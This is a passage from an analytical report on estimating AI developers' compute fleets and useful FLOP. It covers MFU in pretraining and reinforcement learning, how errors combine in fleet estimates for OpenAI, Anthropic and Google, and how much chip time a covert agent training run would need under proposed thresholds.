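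Reflection AI calculated Beam's steady MFU as 21% by rating each GB300 at 2,250 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI counts the same chip as 2.53 H100e, which implies about 2,500 trillion operations a second and would lower the MFU to 19%.

### Chips that spend their time writing

Reinforcement learning further widens the gap between rated and useful compute. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. The chips must generate the attempts, which can each run to thousands of tokens, before the training process can adjust the parameters.

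Generation takes up most of the training time. It accounted for 50% to 76% of each training step in *TAILROLL* (2026), 60% to 80% of training time in *BatchGen* (2026), 70% to 80% in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) and about 70% in *RollPacker* (2025). The share was highest in *History Rhymes* (2025), which used models of 32 billion parameters. It was 84% to 91% with answers of up to 16,000 tokens and more than 95% with answers of up to 32,000 tokens.

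Many chips sit idle during generation because the answers differ so much in length. In the *TAILROLL* tests, the median request took 5 seconds and the slowest 1% took at least 86 seconds. In a simple system, every chip must wait for the longest answer before training can continue. *TAILROLL* reports that chips were idle for 17% to 57% of the generation stage. He et al. put the idle share of GPU resources at over 46% for a leading training system, and on one of their runs the first chip to finish waited for about 76% of the stage.

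All of these papers propose a remedy for the waste, so the researchers had some reason to pick workloads that waste a lot. A developer can also avoid much of the waiting by running generation and training at the same time on separate groups of chips. Reflection AI did this for Beam, with up to 8,576 GB300s generating attempts and 1,920 training on those attempts, so about 82% of the chips were assigned to generation.

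Even a chip that never waits for another chip does little arithmetic while generating text, because it has to read large amounts of data from memory for each token, and its arithmetic units finish their work long before the next data arrives. *RollPacker* reports that GPU utilization peaked near 80% at the start of generation. This utilization figure measures how busy a chip is, which can be far higher than the share of its rated FLOP that it completes.

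Beam's published serving tests allow a rough estimate of that share. In one 16-bit test, each chip generated 211 tokens a second and processed eight input tokens for each one. Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, or about 47 billion FLOP for Beam. Each chip therefore did about 89 trillion useful operations a second, 4% of its rated speed. Each user received 50 tokens a second. Reinforcement learning can tolerate slower answers, which would let each chip handle more of them at once and raise that share.

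If 82% of the chips in a reinforcement learning run worked at 4% MFU and the rest trained at 14%, the average would be about 6%. This is only a guess from one company's figures, and Reflection AI doesn't publish an MFU for its reinforcement learning. If it is roughly right, using an MFU from pretraining could badly overstate the useful FLOP of a developer that spends heavily on reinforcement learning.

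### Turning an H100-year into FLOP

Epoch AI defines the H100e by 8-bit speed, but much training runs in 16-bit arithmetic, at half that rate. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so for one H100-year:

> Rated 8-bit speed: 1,979 trillion × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²² FLOP
>
> Rated 16-bit speed: 989 trillion × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²² FLOP
>
> 16-bit speed at 35% MFU: 3.1 × 10²² × 0.35 ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP

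MFU is a share of a chip's 16-bit speed, so it has to be multiplied by that speed rather than by the 8-bit speed that defines the H100e. The two are easy to mix up because each number is correct on its own. Applying a 35% MFU to the 8-bit speed gives 2.2 × 10²² FLOP per H100e per year, twice the right answer.

The opposite mistake is possible with chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI rates those by dividing their 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed. One H100e of such chips therefore does 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and halving that figure would make the estimate half as large as it should be. New fleets probably contain few of these chips.

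Dean defines the H100e by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. This definition doesn't depend on the number format. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because halving the number of bits doubles its speed. Converting H100e to FLOP still requires choosing a speed. Dean uses 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which at his 40% MFU gives about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP per H100-year.

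Training in 8-bit arithmetic is also becoming practical, which would allow more FLOP per H100-year. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in an 8-bit format. The model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was within 0.1% of the loss from 16-bit training.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles a chip's rated speed, but the actual gain is smaller. In *LLMQ* (2025), which mostly tested consumer graphics cards, 8-bit training was about 50% faster than 16-bit for large enough models. If the same held for an H100 with a 16-bit MFU of 35%, one H100-year would provide about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is 26% of the rated 8-bit figure, so the choice of format matters when quoting an MFU.

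When a run mixes number formats, the cleanest method is to compare each operation with the chip's rated speed in that operation's format. *LLMQ* calculates MFU this way, as does the planning tool in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026). For example, if 80% of a run's operations were 8-bit and 20% were 16-bit, an H100's top speed for that mix would be about 1,650 trillion operations a second.

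For 16-bit work on chips that run all year, the conversion depends on MFU like this:

| MFU | FLOP per H100-year | Comparable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.7 × 10²² | *Deep Ignorance* |
| 35% | 1.1 × 10²² | A common assumption |
| 20% | 6.2 × 10²¹ | Beam pretraining at steady speed |
| 14% | 4.4 × 10²¹ | Beam pretraining with all its interruptions |
| 6% | 1.9 × 10²¹ | The rough guess for reinforcement learning |

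An estimate of a fleet's useful FLOP is 2.75 times higher at a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 55% than at 20%. The top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of OpenAI's fleet is only 1.75 times the bottom, so converting the fleet into FLOP can add more uncertainty than estimating its size. Recent evidence on large models points to the low end of that MFU range or below it. An outsider who assumes 35% for a fleet that trains very large mixture-of-experts models will probably overestimate its useful FLOP.

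### When the conversion matters

An outsider can often avoid estimating MFU by working in H100-years. If a developer declares how many chips each job used and for how long, the outsider can subtract that chip-time from the fleet's estimated capacity without knowing how efficiently any job ran. If the developer declares FLOP instead, the outsider needs an MFU estimate to convert it to chip-time.

Suppose a developer truthfully declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At an MFU of 35%, the outsider would expect it to have taken about 920 H100-years. If the chips achieved only 14% of their rated speed, as Beam's did, it took about 2,300. The extra 1,400 H100-years would appear in the residual as unexplained compute.

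Even if a developer declares its compute in H100-years, an outsider can still misjudge the fleet's utilization. If a fleet of a million H100e is busy 80% of the time and the outsider assumes 90%, they will mistake 100,000 H100-years of idle time a year for undeclared use.

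## How do the separate errors combine?

Every method of estimating a developer's compute multiplies and divides its inputs, so an error in one input changes the estimate by a ratio. If the figure for watts per chip is 10% too low, the chip count comes out 11% too high, whatever the size of the site. Errors can also cancel. An estimator who overstates a site's power by 25% and understates its H100e per megawatt by 20% still gets the right fleet size, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1.

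For this reason, estimators usually give a range as multiples of the median, such as 0.80 to 1.25, which are equally far from 1 in ratio terms (1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25). A log-normal distribution is a bell curve drawn on this ratio scale. Epoch AI switched its price ranges for TPUs and AMD's chips to log-normal ones because the amount of computing a dollar buys changes exponentially over time, but the switch barely changed its results.

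### The rule for combining ranges

The natural logarithm, written ln, turns multiplication into addition, which makes combined errors easy to calculate. On a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The standard deviation of one factor, called sigma, is therefore

> sigma = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

A sigma of 0.10 means that the factor is typically off by about 10%. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one factor gives no hint about the error in another, their sigmas add as squares:

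> combined sigma = √(sigma₁² + sigma₂² + ...)

To turn the result back into a 90% range, the estimator multiplies the median by e^(−1.645 × sigma) for the low end and e^(1.645 × sigma) for the high end.

For example, Epoch AI estimated the GB300's price by taking its range for the GB200, $33,000 to $42,000, and assuming that the newer chip costs 10% to 20% more. The sigmas are 0.073 for the GB200's price and 0.026 for the premium, which combine to 0.078. The resulting range is about $37,600 to $48,600, and Epoch AI uses $38,000 to $49,000. Because the sigmas are squared before they are added, the uncertainty about the premium made the combined sigma only 6% larger than the GB200's.

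### OpenAI's fleet by hand

The same rule gives a rough version of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Three inputs cause most of the ordinary uncertainty in the power estimate:

| Input | 90% range | Sigma | Sigma squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own power figure | 0.90 to 1.20 | 0.087 | 0.0076 |
| IT overhead | 1.00 to 1.35 | 0.091 | 0.0083 |
| Effect of deployment lag on the fleet | 0.83 to 1.16 | 0.102 | 0.0104 |
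| Combined | | 0.162 | 0.0263 |

A sigma of 0.162 gives a range of 0.77 to 1.31 times the median, or 1.33 to 2.27 million H100e. Including the rounding error in OpenAI's published figure, which has a sigma of only 0.011, would not change the result to two decimal places.

The published interval is 0.72 to 1.26 times the median, and both ends are lower than the hand calculation's. Part of the difference comes from lopsided ranges. Epoch AI's median for IT overhead is 1.14, which is closer to 1.00 than to 1.35, so overhead can exceed the median by more than it can fall short, and more overhead means fewer chips. The lag is also lopsided, because a fleet at 0.83 times the median would have to grow by 20% to reach it, while one at 1.16 times the median is only 16% above it. Combining the downward errors separately from the upward ones gives 0.75 to 1.28, which is closer to the published interval.

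Most of the remaining difference at the low end comes from the 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 GW is facility power, in which case the fleet would be between 1.0 and 1.6 million H100e. This possibility moves the median by only about 2%, but by a rough calculation it accounts for about three-quarters of the simulated fleets below 1.25 million H100e.

### If every input is wrong in the same direction

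Someone who distrusts statistics might simply set every input to its worst value. For OpenAI, the three low ends multiply to 0.61 and the three high ends to 1.53:

| Method | Range against the median | Fleet (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding squares | 0.77 to 1.31 | 1.33–2.27 million |
| Adding squares, each side separately | 0.75 to 1.28 | 1.30–2.22 million |
| Epoch AI's simulation | 0.72 to 1.26 | 1.25–2.19 million |
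| Every input at its worst | 0.61 to 1.53 | 1.06–2.66 million |

The worst-case range is much wider because it assumes that all three inputs are at the extremes of their ranges at once. Each input has a 5% chance of falling below the low end of its range. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

The gap between the methods grows with the number of inputs. With nine equally uncertain factors, the worst-case range is nine times as wide as the range for one factor on a logarithmic scale, while the range from adding squares is three times as wide. Combining worst cases over a long calculation can therefore give a range too wide to be useful.

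Still, assuming the worst case for every error at once makes sense when someone is pushing the errors in one direction. A developer that wanted its fleet to look small could round its power figure down, leave out sites that opened in December and quote the date that suited it best. Each choice might be defensible, but the resulting errors would not be independent.

### From chips to useful calculation

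The estimate so far covers only how many chips OpenAI has. Converting that count to the useful FLOP the chips perform in a year requires two more factors, utilization and model FLOP utilization (MFU). OpenAI publishes neither, so the ranges here, 60% to 90% for utilization and 15% to 40% for MFU, are only illustrative.

| What the estimate includes | Combined sigma | Range against the median | Top ÷ bottom |
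|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 0.16 | 0.77 to 1.31 | 1.7 |
| Fleet and utilization | 0.20 | 0.72 to 1.40 | 2.0 |
| Fleet, utilization and MFU | 0.36 | 0.55 to 1.81 | 3.3 |

A fleet that stayed at 1.74 million H100e for a year would do about 9.8 × 10²⁷ useful 16-bit FLOP at the middle of these ranges, with a 90% range of 5.4 × 10²⁷ to 1.8 × 10²⁸.

MFU has a sigma of 0.30, nearly twice the fleet's, and accounts for about two-thirds of the combined sigma squared. If OpenAI published an exact chip count, the range for useful FLOP would narrow only from 0.55–1.81 to 0.59–1.70. If it published its exact MFU but not its chip count, the range would narrow to 0.72–1.40. Estimators should therefore work on the largest error first, because reducing a small one hardly changes the combined error.

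### Errors that move together

Adding the squares of the errors overstates an estimate's precision when the errors tend to go in the same direction. For example, Epoch AI thinks DeepMind gets between 20% and 60% of the half of Google's chips that serves Google Cloud, and between 40% and 80% of the half that Google keeps for its own use. These shares are probably linked, because both would be high if Google's leaders gave Gemini priority over everything else.

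Statisticians measure such a link with a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. Two errors of sizes a and b that add up then combine as

> combined error² = a² + b² + 2 × correlation × a × b

In percentage points of Google's total compute, the error is about 5.8 for the cloud half and 6.0 for the internal half. DeepMind's overall share has a median of 46%, and its range depends on the correlation:

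| Correlation | 90% range for DeepMind's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34% to 62% |
| 0.5 | 32% to 66% |
| 1 | 30% to 70% |

Epoch AI used a correlation of 0.5, and its simulation gave 32% to 67%, almost the same as the hand calculation.

Correlation can also narrow a range. Epoch AI estimates Google's whole fleet by adding the company's Nvidia chips to its TPUs, and treats the two errors as independent, which it calls a simplification. If Epoch has misjudged Google's total spending, both counts could be wrong in the same direction. But if Google bought more Nvidia chips than Epoch thinks, it may have bought fewer TPUs, so the errors would partly cancel. The published range of 4.25–5.85 million H100e would widen to about 4.0–6.1 million if the errors always moved together, and narrow to about 4.6–5.4 million if they always moved in opposite directions.

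Errors can also be linked across time. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for its data on chip components says that its annual estimates are more reliable than its quarterly ones. One reason is that a chip assigned to the wrong quarter usually still falls in the right year, so an overestimate in one quarter is offset by an underestimate in another. An error in price doesn't cancel this way. To estimate how many of the manufacturer TSMC's most advanced silicon wafers were shipped in each quarter of 2025, Epoch AI divided revenue by the same median price, $20,000 a wafer. Its quarterly results were 13%, 6%, 11% and 4% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and its yearly total was about 8% higher. Epoch AI suspects that the fixed price caused the difference, since it would make every quarter's estimate too high if the true price was above $20,000.

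### What a simulation adds

The hand method works only when the uncertain factors multiply and each has a roughly symmetrical range. Real estimates often break these conditions, because some parts are added rather than multiplied, as with Google's chips, and some uncertainties have only two possible answers, such as whether a power figure means IT power or facility power. A Monte Carlo simulation handles all of these cases because it redoes the whole calculation in every round.

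The hand method fails badly for SpaceXAI's fleet. The published interval is 587,000 to 787,000 H100e around a median of 635,000, which corresponds to a sigma of about 0.09. Applying that sigma evenly around the median gives 548,000 to 735,000. The low end is impossible because it is below the 554,000 H100e at Colossus that Epoch AI treats as certain. The high end misses many of the cases in which part of the second phase of Colossus 2 was already running. The simulation gets both ends right because each round either includes some of those chips or leaves them out.

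Simulation adds a very small random error. The chip components model uses 10,000 rounds, so about 500 results lie below the low end of each interval, which is enough to estimate that end to within about 1% for an estimate like OpenAI's. Epoch AI's page on developers' fleets gives OpenAI's interval as 1.25–2.19 million H100e in one place and 1.24–2.17 million in another, presumably from different runs.

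More rounds would remove that difference but wouldn't make the estimate more accurate. If the true IT overhead is 1.5, outside the range the estimators chose, a million rounds will give the same wrong answer as ten thousand, only more precisely.

### Do separate routes help?

A second estimate from different evidence can catch errors that no amount of simulation will find. For OpenAI, power and spending both give an answer:

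| Date | From power (H100e) | From spending (H100e) | Spending against power |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | +32% |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | −6% |

If both intervals are right and the errors are independent, two estimates this uncertain would be within 6% of each other only about one time in six, so the close match for 2025 may be luck. They would differ by at least 32% about 40% of the time, so the gap of that size for 2024 is less alarming than it looks.

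The 2024 figures may still contain a specific error, and a likely source is the conversion from yearly bills to a spending rate on December 31. Anthropic's spending grew about 1.5 times as fast during 2025 as its yearly totals suggested. If the same was true of OpenAI's, its spending rate at the end of 2024 was about $7.9 billion a year rather than $10 billion, and the estimate from spending falls to about 390,000 H100e, almost the same as the estimate from power.

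But this fix raises the spending estimate for the end of 2025 to nearly 2 million H100e, 13% above the power estimate. It also implies that OpenAI's spending rate rose only about 36% during 2024, while its power capacity tripled.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's $6.8 billion bill covered a good deal besides AI chips, or that its power figures for 2023 and 2024 are too low. In May 2026 Epoch AI put OpenAI's fleet at about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate to 384,000 a year later, it supplied about 211,000 H100-years in 2024. The bill would then come to about $3.70 per H100e-hour, well above the $3 or so that one-year H100 contracts cost even in 2023. OpenAI rounded the power figures to 0.2 and 0.6 GW, and rounding alone could put the 2023 figure off by a quarter.

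### Combining two estimates

If two estimates are independent, the best way to combine them is to give more weight to the more precise one. Each gets a weight of 1 ÷ sigma², and the combined sigma follows from

> 1 ÷ combined sigma² = 1 ÷ sigma₁² + 1 ÷ sigma₂²

For the end of 2025, the published intervals correspond to sigmas of about 0.17 for power and 0.23 for spending. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 1.70 million H100e with a sigma of 0.136, or a range of 0.80 to 1.25 times the median. This narrows the interval from 1.25–2.19 million H100e for power alone to about 1.36–2.13 million. The gain is modest because the spending estimate is less precise and gets only about a third of the weight.

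Errors shared by the two routes remove most of that small gain. If the routes' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined range is 0.76 to 1.31, barely narrower than the range from power alone.

The two routes share some errors. Both leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models on its own cloud, which could add up to about 25% to the total. If those chips belong in the total, both estimates are too low, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Both also rely on the same conversion to H100e, so an error in it would affect both.

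A third piece of evidence on OpenAI is too vague to narrow the range much. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is almost certainly OpenAI. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for naming a large customer, but Nvidia didn't say whether this one reached it. An OpenAI fleet of 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That is consistent with Nvidia's statement, but a fleet half or twice that size would be too.

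### Anthropic against OpenAI

For Anthropic, the power and spending evidence seemed to disagree much more. OpenAI's investor memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but press reports put its cloud bill for the year at only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggested explanations including spending that rose late in the year, cheaper chips, less efficient chips and different accounting.

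Anthropic's own accounts support the first of these. If the total for 2025 in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) covers the same costs as the first-half figure from Tom's Hardware, 68% of the year's spending came in the second half. Comparing the two companies' spending rates at the end of December, rather than their bills for the year, raises the ratio from 42% to about 50%.

Differences in chip efficiency explain a little more of the gap. Anthropic relies heavily on Trainium2, which delivers fewer H100e per watt, so with 75% of OpenAI's power it has only 68% of OpenAI's H100e.

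A lower price would have to explain the rest. For Anthropic to have 1.19 million H100e on that budget, it would have to pay about $1.21 per H100e-hour, while OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e imply a price of $1.57 to $1.77. A discount of 23% to 31% is plausible for a company that rents so many Trainiums and TPUs. If Anthropic paid the same as OpenAI, its fleet was 810,000 to 910,000 H100e, which is around the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The cross-check doesn't show whether Anthropic paid less or the memo overstated its power.

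Agreement with outside analysts is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips used 187,000 wafers of TSMC's 2024 capacity for packaging, the stage that joins a chip to its memory, and JP Morgan estimated 192,000. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimated 51,000 and JP Morgan 70,000. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so Epoch AI can't explain the gap on Google, and outsiders can't tell whether the close match on Nvidia is independent confirmation or comes from shared sources.

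### How much of the range is judgment?

Most of the input ranges used for these intervals are educated guesses. In the OpenAI calculation, only the rounding error follows directly from how the company published its figures. Little evidence supports the ranges for IT overhead and deployment lag. Epoch AI describes the range for the accuracy of OpenAI's figure as a "mild upward lean" and cites no measurement for it. Its range for Meta's lab is rougher still, and Epoch AI calls it "vibe-sy".

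Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calls the published ranges confidence intervals, but the methodology page calls them credible intervals, which is the better term because the ranges express beliefs.

The combined estimate depends on guessed inputs. Doubling only the sigma for the accuracy of OpenAI's figure would widen the hand-calculated range from 0.77–1.31 to 0.69–1.44. Raising the assumed chance that OpenAI meant facility power from 10% to 30% would lower the median by only about 5%, but would lower the bottom of the interval from 1.25 million to roughly 1.1 million H100e. Nothing in the public record shows that 10% is a better guess than 30%.

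The best test of a range is whether it contains the true value. Epoch AI's 20% margin for Anthropic's 2025 bill contained the figure the company later reported.

For Trainium2, the original estimate was 2.5 million chips. An interval around it of the usual width for Epoch AI's chip sales data would have had a lower bound of about 1.7 million, above the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed. The estimators later published a model that uses only evidence from Amazon's data centers. It gives 1.9 million, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is just inside that interval, but the model still depends on what Epoch AI calls a "rough guess" that Anthropic had between 60% and 90% of all Trainium2 chips.

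## How much compute would a covert agent training run need?

An error of several hundred thousand H100e in a compute estimate could hide some covert training runs but not others, depending on their size. No law or treaty defines the smallest covert run worth catching. A developer could secretly train a new model from scratch, give extra training to a model it already has, or run a whole research program. The compute needed would range from less than one H100-year to more than 100,000, depending on the project.

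### Training a large model from scratch

Governments have mostly used the size of a training run as a proxy for risk, because FLOP are fairly easy to count and nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers of such models have extra duties such as safety testing. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump repealed it in January 2025.

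The largest run that outsiders know of is bigger than both. In July 2026, Epoch AI still considered this to be the run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and estimated it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may well have used more, but their developers rarely publish enough to tell. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores, which are very indirect evidence.

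An H100-year is about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP at the rated 16-bit speed, so the chip time for a run is

> H100-years = FLOP ÷ (3.1 × 10²² × MFU)

| Run | FLOP | 55% MFU | 35% MFU | 20% MFU | 14% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 580 | 920 | 1,600 | 2,300 |
| Former US reporting line | 10²⁶ | 5,800 | 9,200 | 16,000 | 23,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 46,000 | 80,000 | 114,000 |

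For the newest large models, the columns on the right are probably more accurate. Beam's pretraining was a third of the EU threshold, yet it occupied its chips for about 930 H100-years.

A developer can spread those H100-years over many chips or few. At 35% MFU, a run at the EU threshold would take 11,000 H100s a month, and a run the size of Grok 4 would take 100,000 H100s five and a half months. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center of December 2025 could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 every month, or one every day and a half if a single job could use the whole site. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, or one about every three hours.

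Useful agents can also come from runs below the EU threshold. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, releases open models that it designs for agentic work. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), that model uses 15 billion parameters for each token and trained on 27 trillion tokens. Its larger successor, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, uses 42 billion on the same number of tokens. With the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the pretraining runs come to:

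> MiMo-V2-Flash: 6 × 15 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP
>
> MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 6 × 42 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 35% MFU, the two pretraining runs would take about 220 and 620 H100-years. The larger model would cross the EU threshold only if its later training added more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly half the compute used in its pretraining.

More models are also crossing the 10²⁶ line. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first, and expected about 30 by the start of 2027.

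### Giving an existing model more training

A developer can take a good model that it has already declared and use reinforcement learning to make it better at long tasks. Only the extra training would then be undeclared.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the chip time for its reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training a first version, R1-Zero, took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. Making some of the training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 17 H100-years, since the H800 has the same rated speed as the H100. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost less than $300,000. The compute total leaves out the base model and preparatory experiments on a smaller model, and R1 was built to reason through problems rather than to act as an agent.

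Academic papers on agents report much smaller amounts. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), six runs with different settings each trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on 256 H100s for about 16 hours, or roughly half an H100-year per run. The main experiment in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took 324 runs averaging about 100 H100-hours each, and the whole study took about 61,000 H100-hours. At the low end, the research agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) cost about $1,700 to train, including $180 for calls to other companies' models.

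Companies train agents at a larger scale. Reflection AI used up to 10,496 GB300s at once for Beam's reinforcement learning, equivalent to about 26,600 H100s. A month of training on that many chips would use about 2,200 H100-years, more than twice the compute used for Beam's pretraining.

| Training | Chip time | H100-years |
|---|---|---|
| *DEEPRUBRIC*, one research agent | 750 A100-hours | 0.03 |
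| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, one coding agent | 4,100 H100-hours | 0.5 |
| *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, whole study | 61,000 H100-hours | 7 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, both models | 147,000 H800-hours | 17 |
| Beam, a month at its largest size | 10,496 GB300s | 2,200 |

The first four rows use chip time that the researchers reported, so they don't require a guess about MFU. The last row assumes a duration. The academic studies trained fairly small models on narrow sets of tasks, and a secret copy of one would cause little concern. A covert run that improved a leading company's best model would probably fall between DeepSeek's figure and Beam's, or above Beam's if the company trained for several months.

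Converting FLOP to chip time is much less reliable for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because chips running reinforcement learning spend most of their time generating text. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 160 H100-years at 20% and about 3,200 at 1%.

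### A whole research program

If a covert project had to do its own experiments, it would need several times the compute of its final run. Final runs took about 10% to 23% of research compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. At those shares, a final run at the EU threshold would imply a program of 4,000 to 9,500 H100-years, and one at the former US threshold would imply 40,000 to 95,000. Denain and Wu warn that these are shares of spending, not FLOP, since experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do. Spending is the better measure here, because chips that sit idle between experiments are still part of the fleet the project needs.

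The companies' spending gives a sense of what real programs cost. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy about 8,000 H100-years for MiniMax and 12,000 for Z.ai. Denain and Wu assume prices from $1.50 to $3, which would give 5,400 to 10,700 for MiniMax and 8,200 to 16,400 for Z.ai. Z.ai's figure covers only rented compute, so its true total was probably higher.

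OpenAI's research program was far larger. It accounted for about $5 billion of the $6.8 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. If it used the same share of the roughly 211,000 H100-years that OpenAI's fleet supplied that year, it used about 155,000 H100-years.

A covert project inside a big developer could need much less compute than these ratios suggest. Its researchers could do their experiments under the declared research budget and hide only the final run. They would also start with everything the company already knew. Denain and Wu discuss a similar advantage for companies that follow the leaders, because followers can learn from published papers, rumors and the outputs of leading models. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's low share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

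### Better algorithms shrink the run

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. They clean their training data, change the model's design so that each token needs fewer operations, and improve the training method. A fixed FLOP limit therefore allows more capable models every year.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from five to fourteen months. That means a yearly improvement of about 2.8 times, but anything from 1.8 to 5.3 times is plausible. If those rates still held, this is how the chip time for a model that takes 920 H100-years today would fall:

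| Years from now | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 330 | 170 |
| 2 | 280 | 115 | 33 |
| 3 | 155 | 41 | 6 |

After three years, the fast estimate implies about one twenty-fifth as much compute as the slow one. The evidence is also old, ending in 2023, and comes from text prediction, which is a poor test of an agent.

Progress in reinforcement learning can come in larger jumps. *DEEPRUBRIC* reports that its agent, which cost $1,700 to train, performs competitively with DR Tulu, an earlier open research agent that cost more than $30,000. More detailed feedback on each attempt let the model learn in 140 training steps instead of 1,900. Some of the roughly 17-fold difference in cost depends on hardware and on how quickly the search tools answered. The number of attempts the model needed fell by a smaller factor, 6.8. The method's inventors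 made the comparison, and it covers one kind of task, so it shouldn't be read as a yearly rate. It still shows how quickly a published training cost can become a poor guide to what the next team needs.

Faster chips make a run easier to fit into a small space, though they don't change the number of H100-years it needs. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, a month-long run of 920 H100-years needs about 16 megawatts of IT power on H100s and 9 megawatts on GB200s.

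### Do the best agents need ever larger runs?

Epoch AI estimates, however, that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. If leading agents need that growth, a covert run would have to grow as well to match them, and a run at the EU threshold would soon be too small to matter. Two years of fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would mean a run of 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2027, or about 1.1 million H100-years at 35% MFU.

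If that trend had continued after Grok 4, someone would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run that month. Either growth had slowed or developers hadn't disclosed the larger runs.

Epoch AI also concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model, and scaling up its newer training methods further would have taken more time. Epoch AI thought the drop was temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale those methods. This prediction is hard to check even now that GPT-6 is out, because OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute of its flagship models. Meanwhile, the company's total research compute probably kept rising, with projected spending of about $9 billion in 2025.

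Grok 4 is evidence against relying on size alone. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, though some people suspect xAI's algorithms were behind its competitors'.

There is also a limit to how long developers can train a single model. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips at once.

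These trends are compatible because one is for a fixed level of ability and the other is for the best model available. At the central estimates, over two years the compute needed to train a model as good as today's falls eightfold, while the compute for the largest run rises 25-fold. The falling figure fits the risk of a secret agent with a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into power companies' networks, once some model has that ability. The rising figure is more relevant to the risk that a company will secretly overtake its rivals. That larger run would be easier to find, but an agent could still be dangerous long after better ones exist.

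### What proposed agreements would forbid

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four set numerical thresholds. The lowest are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The other three proposals with thresholds are Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and plans by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

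| Proposal | Ban on runs above | License or monitoring above | Chip clusters that need a license or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
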